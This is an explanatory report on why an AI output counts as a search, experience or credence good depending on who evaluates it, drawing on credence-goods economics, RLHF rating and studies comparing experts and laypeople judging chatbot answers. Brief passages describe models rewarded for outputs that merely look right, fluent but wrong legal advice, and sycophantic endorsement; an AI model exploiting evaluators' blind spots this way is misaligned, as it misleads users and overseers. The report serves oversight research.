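# Why an AI output's class as a search, experience or credence good depends on the evaluator and changes as models improve

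## Search, experience and credence goods, and how AI outputs fit them

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good by looking at it before paying, and an experience good only by using it. A buyer cannot judge a credence good even after using it, and must take the seller's word or pay someone else to assess it. Many people who accept, reject and grade AI outputs cannot tell whether a given output is good, and these classes fit that problem fairly well.

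### Where the classes come from

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in 1970. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates the distinction with two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality because a shopper can see it before buying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality because the shopper has to buy a can to learn it.

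The distinction mattered to Nelson because it determines what keeps a seller honest. An advertiser who misdescribes a dress loses the sale when the customer sees it, but one who misdescribes tuna loses only repeat sales, because the buyer's main control over experience qualities is whether to buy again. In Nelson's model, a sensible shopper tries a fixed number of brands and then stays with the best. All of this requires the buyer to eventually learn how good the product is.

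Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which they described as "expensive to judge even after purchase" (quoted in Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014, *Credence Services*). A buyer might still be able to judge a repair by paying a second mechanic to take the engine apart. A credence good is therefore something whose quality the buyer cannot judge at acceptable cost, even after using it. Repairs were a typical example for Darby and Karni. Tuna is a simpler one. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, mention the question of whether the fishing fleet used dolphin-friendly methods, which a buyer cannot answer by eating the tuna.

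The class belongs to an attribute, meaning one quality of a product, and a product usually has several attributes. A buyer learns how a can of tuna tastes by eating it but never learns its history. Lantzy and colleagues give the example of a restaurant meal. The diner reads the price on the menu, learns the taste by eating, and goes home without knowing whether the ingredients were organic. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economic research on how consumers gather information, had already recommended applying the terms to attributes instead of whole goods to resolve a difficulty in the classification. Calling a whole product a "search good" or a "credence good" is shorthand for the class of its most important attribute.

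### Two senses of "credence good"

Later writers used the term "credence good" in two senses. Some papers use it in the hidden-quality sense, for a good whose quality stays hidden even after use. For example, a buyer of organic food or low-emission electricity knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it.

Other papers use "credence good" in the unknown-need sense, for goods where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. This sense dominates the economics of doctors, mechanics and taxi drivers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a broken-down car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the garage replaces the whole engine, the car runs just as well, and the owner does not notice that he has paid for far more than he needed. The garage might also do too little, or bill for work it never did.

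The two senses of "credence good" overlap a good deal. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, note that the expert seller has the advantage before the sale and often keeps it afterwards, because the customer cannot verify what she received. But the senses differ in one case, where the customer can tell that the service failed, such as when a car still will not start after a repair. Economists who use the unknown-need sense count this "undertreatment" among the standard problems of credence goods. In the hidden-quality sense, it is an ordinary experience quality, because the customer discovered it through use.

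The difference affects the remedies too. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that making sellers liable for an insufficient repair greatly improved efficiency, while letting buyers verify which repair they had received helped little at best. Outside a laboratory, though, somebody has to establish that the repair was insufficient, so a liability rule can't be enforced when the quality stays hidden from everyone the buyer can afford to ask.

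From here on, this report uses "credence good" in the hidden-quality sense. The question is whether the person judging an AI output can find out that it is faulty, which matters even when nobody profits from the fault.

### Inspecting, accepting and using an AI output

An evaluator is anyone who judges an AI output. A rater is an evaluator whose judgments developers use to train or test a model. The stages of a purchase apply to both, with one exception.

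| Stage | Buying canned tuna | Using an AI system | Rating outputs for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reading the label and price | Reading the output and checking it before relying on it | The same, within the time allowed |
| Purchase | Paying | Accepting the output | Scoring it, or preferring it to another |
| Use | Eating the tuna | Acting on the output | Usually none |

Inspection ends and use begins when someone relies on the output. A programmer who runs AI-written code on test data before putting it into service is still inspecting it, and the code is in use once customers depend on it.

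A can of tuna hides its contents, whereas a reader can see every word of a written AI answer. Inspection can still fail because the reader may not know whether a cited court case exists, whether a dose is safe, or whether code would withstand an attack. A fluent wrong answer looks much like a fluent right one to someone who does not know the subject. Clarity is therefore a search attribute for almost anyone who reads the language, while correctness can be a search, experience or credence attribute.

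Raters matter so much because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that they prefer. Usually, the model generates two or more answers to the same request and a rater picks the best one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Because the training is based on raters' preferences, it rewards truth only as far as the raters could recognise it.

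Raters usually judge an AI output by inspecting it, not by using it. A rater who compares two answers to a question about a tax return picks one and moves on to the next pair, without filing the return and waiting to hear from the tax office. If anyone does use the answer, the result comes after she has rated it, or only somebody else sees it. An experience attribute is therefore as hard for her to judge as a credence attribute, unless she has met the same sort of output in her own work and remembers how it turned out. Nelson's shopper samples several brands and keeps the best, but the rater has to choose without trying either answer. Some ratings do draw on use, since developers can run code against automatic tests before anyone scores it, and a chatbot user who clicks the thumbs-down a day later may well have acted on the advice.

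Raters who cannot judge correctness will normally enter a choice anyway, and buyers seem to behave similarly. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 reviews from the Washington area on the review site Yelp. Reviews of doctors and mechanics contained more unsupported claims than reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. They also contained more comments on credence attributes, which patients and car owners are badly placed to assess. The sample is small and the work was still in progress, so it only hints that people give verdicts on qualities they cannot check. A developer cannot tell from a score alone which verdicts those were.

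AI researchers have their own name for the wider difficulty. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot reliably judge the outputs unaided. In the economists' vocabulary, it covers credence attributes and also those experience attributes that somebody has to rate too early. (Training on raters' approval can make matters worse by rewarding outputs that merely look right, but the difficulty exists before any such effect.)

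### Earlier applications to AI

Several writers have already carried ideas from these markets over to AI. They differ most in what they suppose the buyer to know.

*AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, comes closest to the hidden-quality sense. In its account, users can usually observe an AI service's price, interface quality and response speed. Even after use, they can often observe only imperfectly its reliability, its risk of hallucination (a confident false statement) and the eventual cost of an error. The preprint models two firms that each offer either a low-quality or a high-quality AI system. The high-quality system makes fewer errors but costs more and runs slower. Its maker can buy a credible certificate, which only some users know how to interpret. Under some conditions, both firms sell the low-quality system, even though people would be better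 off overall if one firm sold the high-quality system.

In that model, users differ in whether they can read a certificate. This difference matters for policy, but it is quite different from the ability to check an answer. The product in the model is also a whole service rather than a single answer, and a user may know roughly how often a service errs without knowing whether a particular answer is wrong.

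*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses the unknown-need sense of a credence good. Its experiments put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the role of expert seller. Each market had four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and knew those odds but not which problem she had. The seller received a perfectly accurate diagnosis and chose between a costly treatment that solved either problem and a cheap one that solved only the small problem. The buyer gained 10 if her problem was solved and nothing if it wasn't, and she paid the price either way. Staying out of the market paid 1.6.

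When language models played both buyers and sellers and no liability rule applied, no transaction succeeded. Erlei attributes this to aggressive pricing by sellers and distrust among buyers. Human buyers were also less willing to approach a language-model seller when there was no liability. These findings concern exploitation and trust. They cannot show whether a reader could have told a wrong answer from a right one, because the buyer learns at once from her payoff whether the seller solved her problem, and the diagnosis is always right, so sellers make no honest mistakes. The market does resemble RLHF in that it runs for a single round, so a buyer who learns that a seller cheated her cannot use that knowledge in a later purchase.

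In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) treat scalable oversight as the same problem economists face in pricing information from a better-informed seller. A buyer of information usually can't see it before paying, since seeing it would mean already having it. An RLHF rater doesn't have this difficulty, because she reads the output before she scores it. But the seller, in this case the model, still has an informational advantage, as a small example in the paper shows.

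Suppose a buyer forecasts a 10% chance that an event will happen. One fact would raise her estimate to 40%, but a second fact puts the first in context and brings the estimate down to 20%. The seller knows both. If she pays for how much better her forecast looks to her after reading, the seller earns more by misleading her with only the first fact, even though she reads everything she is given. The paper scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the event occurs, her score improves by log 4 with the first fact alone and by log 2 with both. The gap widens when the improvement is averaged over both outcomes, using the probabilities she believes after reading. In natural logarithms, the average is then about 0.31 with the first fact alone and 0.04 with both.

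The buyer in this example starts with the same beliefs as everyone else, updates them correctly and knows what each outcome is worth to her. She lacks only a fact. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a remedy that suits such a buyer, which is to let her acquire further information about the information on offer before she decides, with a language model reading it for her. They concede that their version for AI training is imperfect. Many actual raters, however, lack more than a fact. A layperson who is given the missing step of a proof may learn nothing from it because she cannot follow it.

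### The same attribute before three evaluators

The same output can also belong to different classes for different evaluators. Suppose AI-written accounting software rounds the tax wrongly. An expert can check the reasoning behind an output, so she finds the faulty line by reading the code, and correctness is a search attribute for her. A practitioner uses such outputs in his work and sees the results. He misses the fault when he reads the code but learns of it when the quarterly totals fail to match, so correctness is an experience attribute for him. A layperson can't find the fault in the code or recognize it from the results. He keeps using the software, and if he notices a discrepancy, he blames the bank. For him, correctness is a credence attribute. Dulleck and Kerschbamer made a similar point when they remarked that a customer who can diagnose the problem himself may face no credence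 problem.

Whether an AI output is a search, experience or credence good depends on both the attribute being judged and the person judging it, and can change as models improve. If the crude mistakes in code disappear first, an expert may miss the remaining faults in an hour's reading, and correctness would then stop being a search attribute even for her. Better checking tools could make it one again.

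This scheme is probably too simple. Experts miss faults under time pressure, and many faults never show up in a practitioner's results or show up in ways he can't trace to their source. An expert on tax law may be a layperson about software security. Whether the scheme holds in such cases depends on what determines an output's class for a given evaluator, whether people with more knowledge catch more faults (in repair shops and hospitals as well as with chatbots), how much people learn from using an output, and which faults remain as models improve. This matters when developers recruit evaluators. A developer who pays laypeople to rate a credence attribute gets opinions about something they cannot judge, but experts' advantage may shrink with each new model.

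## Why the class depends on who is judging

Dulleck and Kerschbamer had in mind a patient with medical training when they remarked that some customers can diagnose their own problems. She might be able to tell whether the treatment her physician proposes is necessary. A patient without that training would have to take the physician's word for the same treatment.

Their article opens with the folk advice that car owners should ask the mechanic for the old part whenever he replaces one. Any owner who does this can check that the mechanic replaced something, but only an owner who can recognise a worn part can tell whether the car needed a new one.

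Explanations have the same limit. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) describes a 1992 study in which a neurosurgeon taught 106 patients about the neck or back operation they were about to have. The patients scored 43.5% on average in a basic written test straight afterwards.

Making information easier to get does not seem to change a good's class by itself. Klein argued in 1998 that the web could turn experience goods into search goods, because shoppers could compare products more easily, weigh different attributes, and try out products such as software before paying. *Has the web transformed experience goods into search goods?* (Nakayama, Sutcliffe and Wan, 2010) reports a 2008 survey of 557 people that tested this idea. Respondents rated six products, including computers, cars and vitamins, on a scale from search through experience to credence. One group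 imagined shopping without the web, another with only the web, and a third with any source they liked. The three groups gave nearly the same ratings.

Within each group, though, people disagreed about the same product. One large cluster of respondents typically placed it near the search end and another near experience, and a few called it a pure credence good. People with more online shopping experience rated every product except vitamins slightly closer to the search end, but this factor, age and the others that mattered together explained at most 3.3% of the variation in ratings.

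These ratings reflect what people think they can judge, which they may overestimate. The average rating for vitamins fell just on the search side of "experience", although people who take vitamins can rarely tell whether they did anything. Nakayama and colleagues suspect that consumers find it hard to admit that a product has qualities they cannot know. Developers therefore have to measure which errors evaluators catch, because asking evaluators what they can judge is not enough.

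### Detection on inspection and through use

Two probabilities are enough to describe the three classes. Take one attribute of an output, one kind of fault, and one evaluator. Detection on inspection, or p, is the probability that she finds the fault by examining the output within the time allowed. Detection through use, or q, is the probability that use reveals a fault she missed and that she traces it to the output. The share of faults she never finds is then

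(1 − p)(1 − q).

If p is high, the attribute is a search attribute for her. If p is low and q is high, it is an experience attribute, and if both are low, it is a credence attribute. The boundary between high and low is not sharp, and the values below are illustrations rather than measurements.

An evaluator counts as finding a fault only if she points to it. If rejecting the output were enough, an evaluator who rejected every output would count as finding every fault, even though her verdicts would give no information about which outputs were sound.

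The share of faults never found doesn't show when the others are found. An evaluator with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 and one with p = 0 and q = 0.9 both miss 10% of faults for good. But the first catches most faults before anyone relies on the output, while the second catches them only afterwards. Catching faults late is tolerable for a slow spreadsheet and much less so for a drug dose.

Knowledge, time and access to evidence all affect p, and the effect of each depends on the others. Suppose a reader who knows the subject has a 50% chance of finding a particular fault in each ten minutes of reading. Her p is 0.5 after ten minutes, 0.75 after twenty and about 0.88 after thirty. A reader who doesn't know enough to recognise the fault gains almost nothing from the extra twenty minutes. Knowledge also does not help much if the evidence is missing. A tax adviser can't tell whether a deduction is valid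 without knowing what her client spent the money on.

The probability q applies only to faults that inspection has missed, so averaging over all faults can overstate it. Suppose half of all faults are obvious, with a 0.9 chance of detection during inspection and the same chance during use, and half are subtle, with a 0.1 chance at each stage. The evaluator never finds 1% of the obvious faults and 81% of the subtle ones, or 41% overall. Using the average detection rate of 0.5 at each stage would give only 25%. That figure is too low because most of the faults that survive inspection are subtle, and use rarely reveals those. The correct q for this mixture is 0.18.

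### A query that counts refunds twice

The founder of an online shop asks an AI system to write a database query, a short piece of code that retrieves figures from stored records, to calculate monthly revenue. In March, the shop sold $100,000 of goods and refunded $4,000, so its revenue was $96,000. The shop's sales table already lists each refund as a negative sale, so it correctly adds up to $96,000. The query totals that table, then subtracts the refunds a second time using a separate refunds table. It runs without an error message and returns $92,000.

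Three people at the shop look at the query. A data engineer reads code like this every day. An accountant uses the monthly figure to prepare the books, and the founder just wants to know how the business is doing.

| Evaluator | p | q | Found on inspection | Found through use | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Accountant | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10% | 72% | 18% |
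| Founder | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2% | 5% | 93% |

The engineer sees the second subtraction, looks at the sales table and finds the refunds already there. Correctness is a search attribute for her, but only because she can open the table. If she had only the code, she could not know that the first total already allowed for refunds. Her p might drop to 0.2, and with the same q she would never find 16% of such faults, nearly as many as the accountant misses.

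The accountant reads the query and sees nothing odd about subtracting refunds from sales. At the end of the month, his books show $96,000 and the query shows $92,000. The $4,000 gap equals the month's refunds, so he soon works out what happened. Correctness is an experience attribute for him only because he can compare the query's figure with his books. The founder, who has nothing to compare it with, reads $92,000, supposes that March was slow, and perhaps spends more on advertising. For him, correctness is a credence attribute, even though he uses the output as much as anyone.

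If all three rated the query for training without using it, only the p column would count. The accountant would then be only a little better than the founder, catching 10% of these faults against 2%. But someone who has spent an afternoon tracing a missing $4,000 will probably check for double-counted refunds next time, which raises his p for that fault. An experience attribute can therefore become a search attribute for an evaluator who has learned from earlier outputs.

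Expertise matters much less for judging the query's speed than for judging its other attribute. The engineer can spot some slow queries by reading them, but how long this one takes depends on how many sales the shop has recorded and what else the database is doing at the time. She can't learn that from a trial on a small test database. Once the query is in service, anyone who runs it finds out how slow it is by waiting, without knowing any accounting or programming. Speed therefore has a low p and a q close to 1 for all three people, which makes it an experience attribute for all of them.

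### Pharmacists, physicians and taxi passengers

Researchers have tested how knowledge affects buyers in several human markets and, more recently, how it affects people judging AI outputs. The studies of human markets compare informed buyers with uninformed ones. In these studies, researchers did not plant faults and count how many each buyer found, so we can only infer p from what buyers chose or how sellers treated them.

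Headache pills are a fairly clean comparison because the branded and store-brand versions are equivalent. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) found in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* that pharmacists chose the national brand 9% of the time, against 26% for the average consumer. Both can read the active ingredient on the packet, but the pharmacist knows that nothing else on it matters. Taking the pill would not teach the other shopper much, because if her headache goes away, she can't tell whether the cheaper pill would have worked as well.

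These figures only measure purchases, and shoppers can make the right purchase for the wrong reason. The average consumer also bought the store brand 74% of the time, and many of those shoppers may simply have picked the cheapest box. Similarly, a rater who guesses between two answers will choose the better one half the time. The 17-percentage-point gap strongly suggests that pharmacists know something other shoppers don't, but it doesn't show how many of the other shoppers could judge the products.

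Bronnenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern among chefs. When buying staples such as salt and sugar, chefs chose national brands less often than similar people who were not chefs, by 12 percentage points of their purchases. Across 50 health categories and 241 food and drink categories, misinformation seemed to explain a sizable share of the premium people pay for branded health products, but a much smaller share for most food and drink. That fits the model, since anyone can learn how a biscuit tastes by eating it. But brands of biscuit also differ, so paying more for one need not be a mistake.

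Childbirth is a harder case because the informed buyer still has to deal with a better-informed seller. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) compared mothers who were physicians with other mothers in California and Texas. The main Californian sample covered 582,528 first births to couples with at least one college degree between them, including 3,286 births to physicians. After adjusting for age, health risks and many other factors, Johnson and Rehavi concluded that physicians were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean. The estimates ranged from 7% in California to 8.5% in Texas. Only about a quarter of the gap arose because physicians went to different hospitals or doctors.

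In California, the whole gap came from operations that doctors decided on after labour had begun. There was no difference in planned caesareans, for which medical guidelines are clearer. In Texas, where Johnson and Rehavi knew most physician mothers' specialties, physicians in fields relevant to surgery or childbirth had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of non-physicians. For physicians in other fields, the difference was only about 1 point.

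Financial incentives seem to have affected the care of patients who weren't physicians themselves. Doctors usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, but some Californian hospitals belonged to a health insurer that paid most of its doctors a salary and had reason to avoid the operation. The caesarean rate for non-physician patients was nearly 5 percentage points lower in those hospitals than in others. The risk-adjusted rate for patients who were physicians was about the same in both kinds of hospital.

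This evidence shows that physician-mothers received different treatment. It supports, but does not prove, the explanation that they did so because they could judge the advice. Frakes and colleagues object that physicians may prefer less intensive care. But Johnson and Rehavi found that physician-mothers were more likely to have labour induced and, in Texas, to have an epidural. Outside the insurer's hospitals, they also had fewer serious tears and infections, so they do not appear to have been refusing operations they needed.

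A patient may also benefit from her knowledge without ever using it. In Johnson and Rehavi's model, the obstetrician doesn't know for certain whether a patient is informed, but sees clues such as her profession. He earns an extra profit π from a caesarean and dislikes being caught giving bad advice. Let s be the probability he attaches to her being informed. In the simplest version, he recommends the operation when her need for it falls short of the proper threshold by as much as

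π(1 − s) / 2s.

The shortfall is 1.5π at s = 0.25 and 0.5π at s = 0.5, and it disappears at s = 1. A moderate chance that the patient will see through the advice removes much of the distortion. Some of the physicians' advantage could therefore come from what their obstetricians expected them to know.

A taxi experiment in Athens isolated that expectation. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent researchers out as undercover passengers and recorded how drivers treated them. In the design described in the 2011 working version, three men in their late twenties took taxis from the same stand to the same destination, a minute or two apart, with hidden satellite loggers to record the route. One gave the address in Greek and said nothing else. Another also spoke Greek but mentioned that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested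 that he didn't know the Greek tariff rules either.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise the results of the published study, which used 348 rides. Drivers took detours about twice as long with both kinds of stranger as with the apparent local. Passengers who seemed not to know the tariff had a 22% chance of being overcharged, against 6% for the others. A Greek visitor from another town was therefore vulnerable to detours but fairly safe from overcharging, because the same tariff applies all over Greece. The same passenger needed different knowledge to judge the route and the bill.

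The three men in the experiment switched between roles, so only their apparent knowledge changed, and the experiment did not measure what passengers could detect. It shows that drivers cheat people who seem ignorant, and it suggests that drivers expect those who seem informed to notice. The working version, based on 174 rides, also reported that passengers who looked richer seemed to suffer more fraud. The published study, which had twice as many rides, did not find that effect.

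Records of ordinary taxi trips are consistent with the experiment. Miao, Chu and Chu (2025), in *Overtreated By Taxi Drivers*, matched trips to and from hotels with trips to and from nearby homes at similar times, and found that the hotel trips were longer and more expensive. Hotel guests are mostly visitors, but they may differ from residents in other ways. Trips from luxury homes were also longer than trips from nearby public housing, even though people in luxury homes are unlikely to know the city less well.

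The comparison with AI is only partial. A driver chooses his route after sizing up the passenger, but the shop's query double-counts refunds whether the engineer or the founder opens the file. An evaluator of a finished output has to find the fault, because looking knowledgeable won't prevent it.

### Informed buyers who do no better

A little knowledge can cost a customer money. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a field experiment in which undercover customers took computers to repair shops and offered a correct diagnosis, an incorrect one or none. Compared with offering none, a correct diagnosis made no difference to the price, while an incorrect one doubled it. A customer who looked the problem up online could not tell whether her diagnosis was correct, so she would have been better off not mentioning it.

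Customers who always judge their needs correctly can still make a market worse. *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* (Jost, Reik and Ressi, 2021) models a single seller who offers a cheap repair for minor problems and an expensive one that fixes any problem. Customers can see which repair they received, but can't hold the seller liable if it fails. Only some customers know which repair they need.

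Suppose a working car is worth $100 to its owner, the two repairs cost the seller $25 and $50, and half of all problems are major. (The numbers come from one of the paper's graphs, multiplied by 100.) If no customer is informed, the seller charges $87.50 for the cheap repair and $112.50 for the expensive one. He makes $62.50 either way, so he has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. Uninformed customers accept these prices because they don't know which problem they have, and the average price is the $100 that a working car is worth to them.

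An informed customer with a major problem will not pay $112.50 for a repair worth $100 to him, so he stays away and his car goes unrepaired. As the share of informed customers grows, the seller changes his prices.

| Informed customers | Cheap / expensive repair | Who buys | Average gain per customer, including the seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $87.50 / $112.50 | Everyone | $62.50 |
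| Up to 40% | $87.50 / $112.50 | Everyone except informed customers with major problems | Falls towards $52.50 |
| 40% to 80% | $75 / $100 | Everyone | $62.50 |
| Over 80% | $100 / $100 | Informed customers only | Rises from $50 towards $62.50 |

Above 80%, the seller makes more by charging $100 for everything. He could then give uninformed customers the cheap repair every time, and they leave because they expect him to. Jost and colleagues also show that the result depends on the rules. More information generally helps when customers can't see which repair they received, but it makes no difference when the seller is liable for failures.

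This is a theoretical model with one seller, and nobody has shown that real repair shops price this way. It doesn't contradict the claim that the class depends on who is judging, because its informed customers judge their needs perfectly. The model shows that adding people who can judge doesn't always improve the outcome for everyone. The harm comes entirely from prices and from customers leaving, and neither has an obvious counterpart when a rater scores an AI answer.

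The most troublesome evidence comes from Frakes and colleagues, who studied physicians as patients across a much wider range of care than childbirth. They used ten years of records from the US military's health system to compare nearly 35,000 physicians with other military officers, and the physicians' families with the other officers' families. To reduce the chance that differences in health or tastes explained the results, they looked at both care that guidelines recommend for nearly everyone, such as statins for heart disease, and care with little value, such as a chest X-ray before eye surgery. They used both kinds because someone who merely disliked treatment would receive less of each.

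Physicians did only slightly better. They received less low-value care in most comparisons, but the difference was generally under a fifth of the gap between what other officers received and what the guidelines recommended. For high-value care, they did the same or slightly better. Caesareans were one of the areas where physicians did comparatively well. Physician-mothers' rate was not significantly lower overall, but after excluding twins, breech births and women with a previous caesarean, it was 2.9 percentage points lower, about 15% of the average.

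If expertise made the value of a medical test a search attribute, one might expect physicians to do much better than this. One explanation is that they can judge the advice but follow it anyway. In a passage quoted by The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, Frakes and colleagues suggested that even nearly fully informed patients may defer to the physician treating them. A patient's treatment depends on her willingness to argue as well as her judgment. Such deference would matter less for someone rating AI outputs, who enters her own verdict and has no treating physician to defer to.

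Another possibility is that many of the physicians could not judge the care in question. A psychiatrist may never have needed to learn which tests are useless before a cataract operation. Johnson and Rehavi's figures for Texas fit this explanation, since physicians from unrelated specialties had nearly the same caesarean rate as everyone else. An average over all physicians would then combine those for whom the value of a test is a search attribute with those who, on that question, are close to laypeople.

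## One AI output judged by experts, practitioners and laypeople

People's verdicts on AI outputs should be more direct evidence of what they can judge than medical records are. The best test would show outputs with known faults to people with different amounts of expertise and count the faults each person pointed out. Researchers have mostly asked easier questions, such as which of two answers is better or how far the reader trusts an answer, and these measure p only indirectly. They have also mostly compared experts with laypeople and rarely included practitioners.

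### Medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers, and the researchers used those judgments to class 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. Then 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

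| Laypeople's ratings | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trusted it (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood it (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The laypeople rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers. They also rejected 5% of the high-accuracy AI answers, so some of their rejections probably had nothing to do with faults. Even if all their rejections of low-accuracy answers were for the right reason, their p would be just 0.13.

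These figures may make laypeople look worse than they were. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate, so some answers in that group may have contained no definite error. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. Three of them later rated the HealthTap doctors' answers too, and scored the AI answers significantly lower on accuracy than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. Knowing the source may not explain the whole contrast, because different people gave the two sets of ratings. But if it explains part of the contrast, some of the laypeople's apparent false approvals were correct.

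Patients and physicians can also disagree about which answers are more accurate. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, both groups rated answers from ChatGPT and doctors about inflammatory bowel disease. Physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while patients rated ChatGPT's slightly higher. Patients are arguably closer to practitioners than the general public is, since they have lived with the results of medical advice, but they still disagreed with the physicians. Neither group saw a difference in overall quality, so a developer who collected only overall scores would have missed the disagreement.

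Laypeople do not trust every chatbot answer, though. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. When a message asked for general information, the panel trusted the chatbot's replies about as much as the physicians'. When it called for a medical decision, 49% of the ratings described the chatbot's reply as "not" or only "slightly" trustworthy, compared with 7% for physicians. The ratings do not show that anyone had found an error. The panel also considered the chatbot's replies to these messages much less complete, and a patient may not need medical training to notice that a reply does not answer her question.

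Laypeople may catch more when someone tells them what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected about 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once without instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers studied endorsement, which means agreeing with the poster about why something happened or who was in the wrong. The poster may be right, but endorsement can also reinforce a mistaken grievance while sounding kind.

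Lay raters, deciding by majority vote, found 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. They also reported endorsement in 14% of the replies that had none. A single layperson might do worse, because the 60% comes from pooled votes on cases clear enough for both trained raters to spot.

Lay raters nevertheless scored the friend's and the therapist's replies as about equally helpful, even though the friend endorsed more and offered fewer alternative interpretations. Whether raters detect a fault on inspection therefore depends on what they are asked as well as who they are. An RLHF rater is usually asked only which reply is better, and her choice may not reflect a fault that she would have found if asked about it.

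### Advice on law and diet

For legal advice, the evidence concerns what laypeople prefer. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from ChatGPT and three UK lawyers to the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Members of the public rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. Fifty people who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. When the researchers repeated the test with 78 new people, the averages were closer, at 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people, who knew the source, rated the two about equally.

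The median participant in the first experiment finished in just under 15 minutes. That left about 45 seconds for each of 20 cases, two of which were attention checks. This is enough time to read a paragraph of advice but not to look up a statute.

Nobody checked whether the advice was right, so the preference for the model may have been justified. In one of the questions, a homeowner writes that his council has rejected his planned metal fence and told him to build a plain timber one. The model's answer cites two planning acts and advises him to comply. The lawyer explains that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets the height requirements, and that limits on colour or material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. If the lawyer is right, the model's advice may have led the homeowner to give up a fence he was entitled to build. A layperson who read both answers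 would see that they conflict, but one who read only the model's would have little reason to doubt it, because it is fluent and cites legislation.

Legal experts do find faults of this kind. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), AI systems took a written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee pointed out many legal and logical weaknesses in their answers. GPT-4o marked the same answers but overlooked most of these weaknesses and gave higher scores.

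*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgments of experts, laypeople and a language model. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose the better answer in 25 pairs of AI answers from their own field. Ten laypeople per field and GPT-4 did the same.

| How often they chose the same answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
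|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| An expert and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| A layperson and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

When Szymanski and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an expert, its agreement with experts rose by 4 percentage points and its agreement with laypeople fell by 4. They suggest that developers trained such models mainly on laypeople's preferences. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

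These figures do not show how often laypeople and experts agreed with each other. In dietetics, laypeople differed from GPT-4 on 20% of choices and experts differed from it on 36%. Each choice had only two answers, so a layperson and an expert disagree when exactly one of them differs from GPT-4. If the expert also differed from GPT-4 wherever the layperson did, the two disagreed on only 16% of choices. If they never differed from it on the same choice, they disagreed on 56%. Their rate of agreement could therefore be anything from 44% to 84%. Two dietitians agreed 75% of the time, so laypeople may have agreed with dietitians as often as dietitians agreed with each other.

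The experts' comments are better evidence that they noticed things laypeople would miss. One dietitian rejected a claim that carbohydrates by themselves raise a particular risk. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. A reader needs some training to spot either problem.

### Judging by style

If laypeople cannot judge whether an answer is correct, they have to judge something else, such as its style. In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that style could earn a weak model high ratings. They trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers to imitate it. Seventy-one crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

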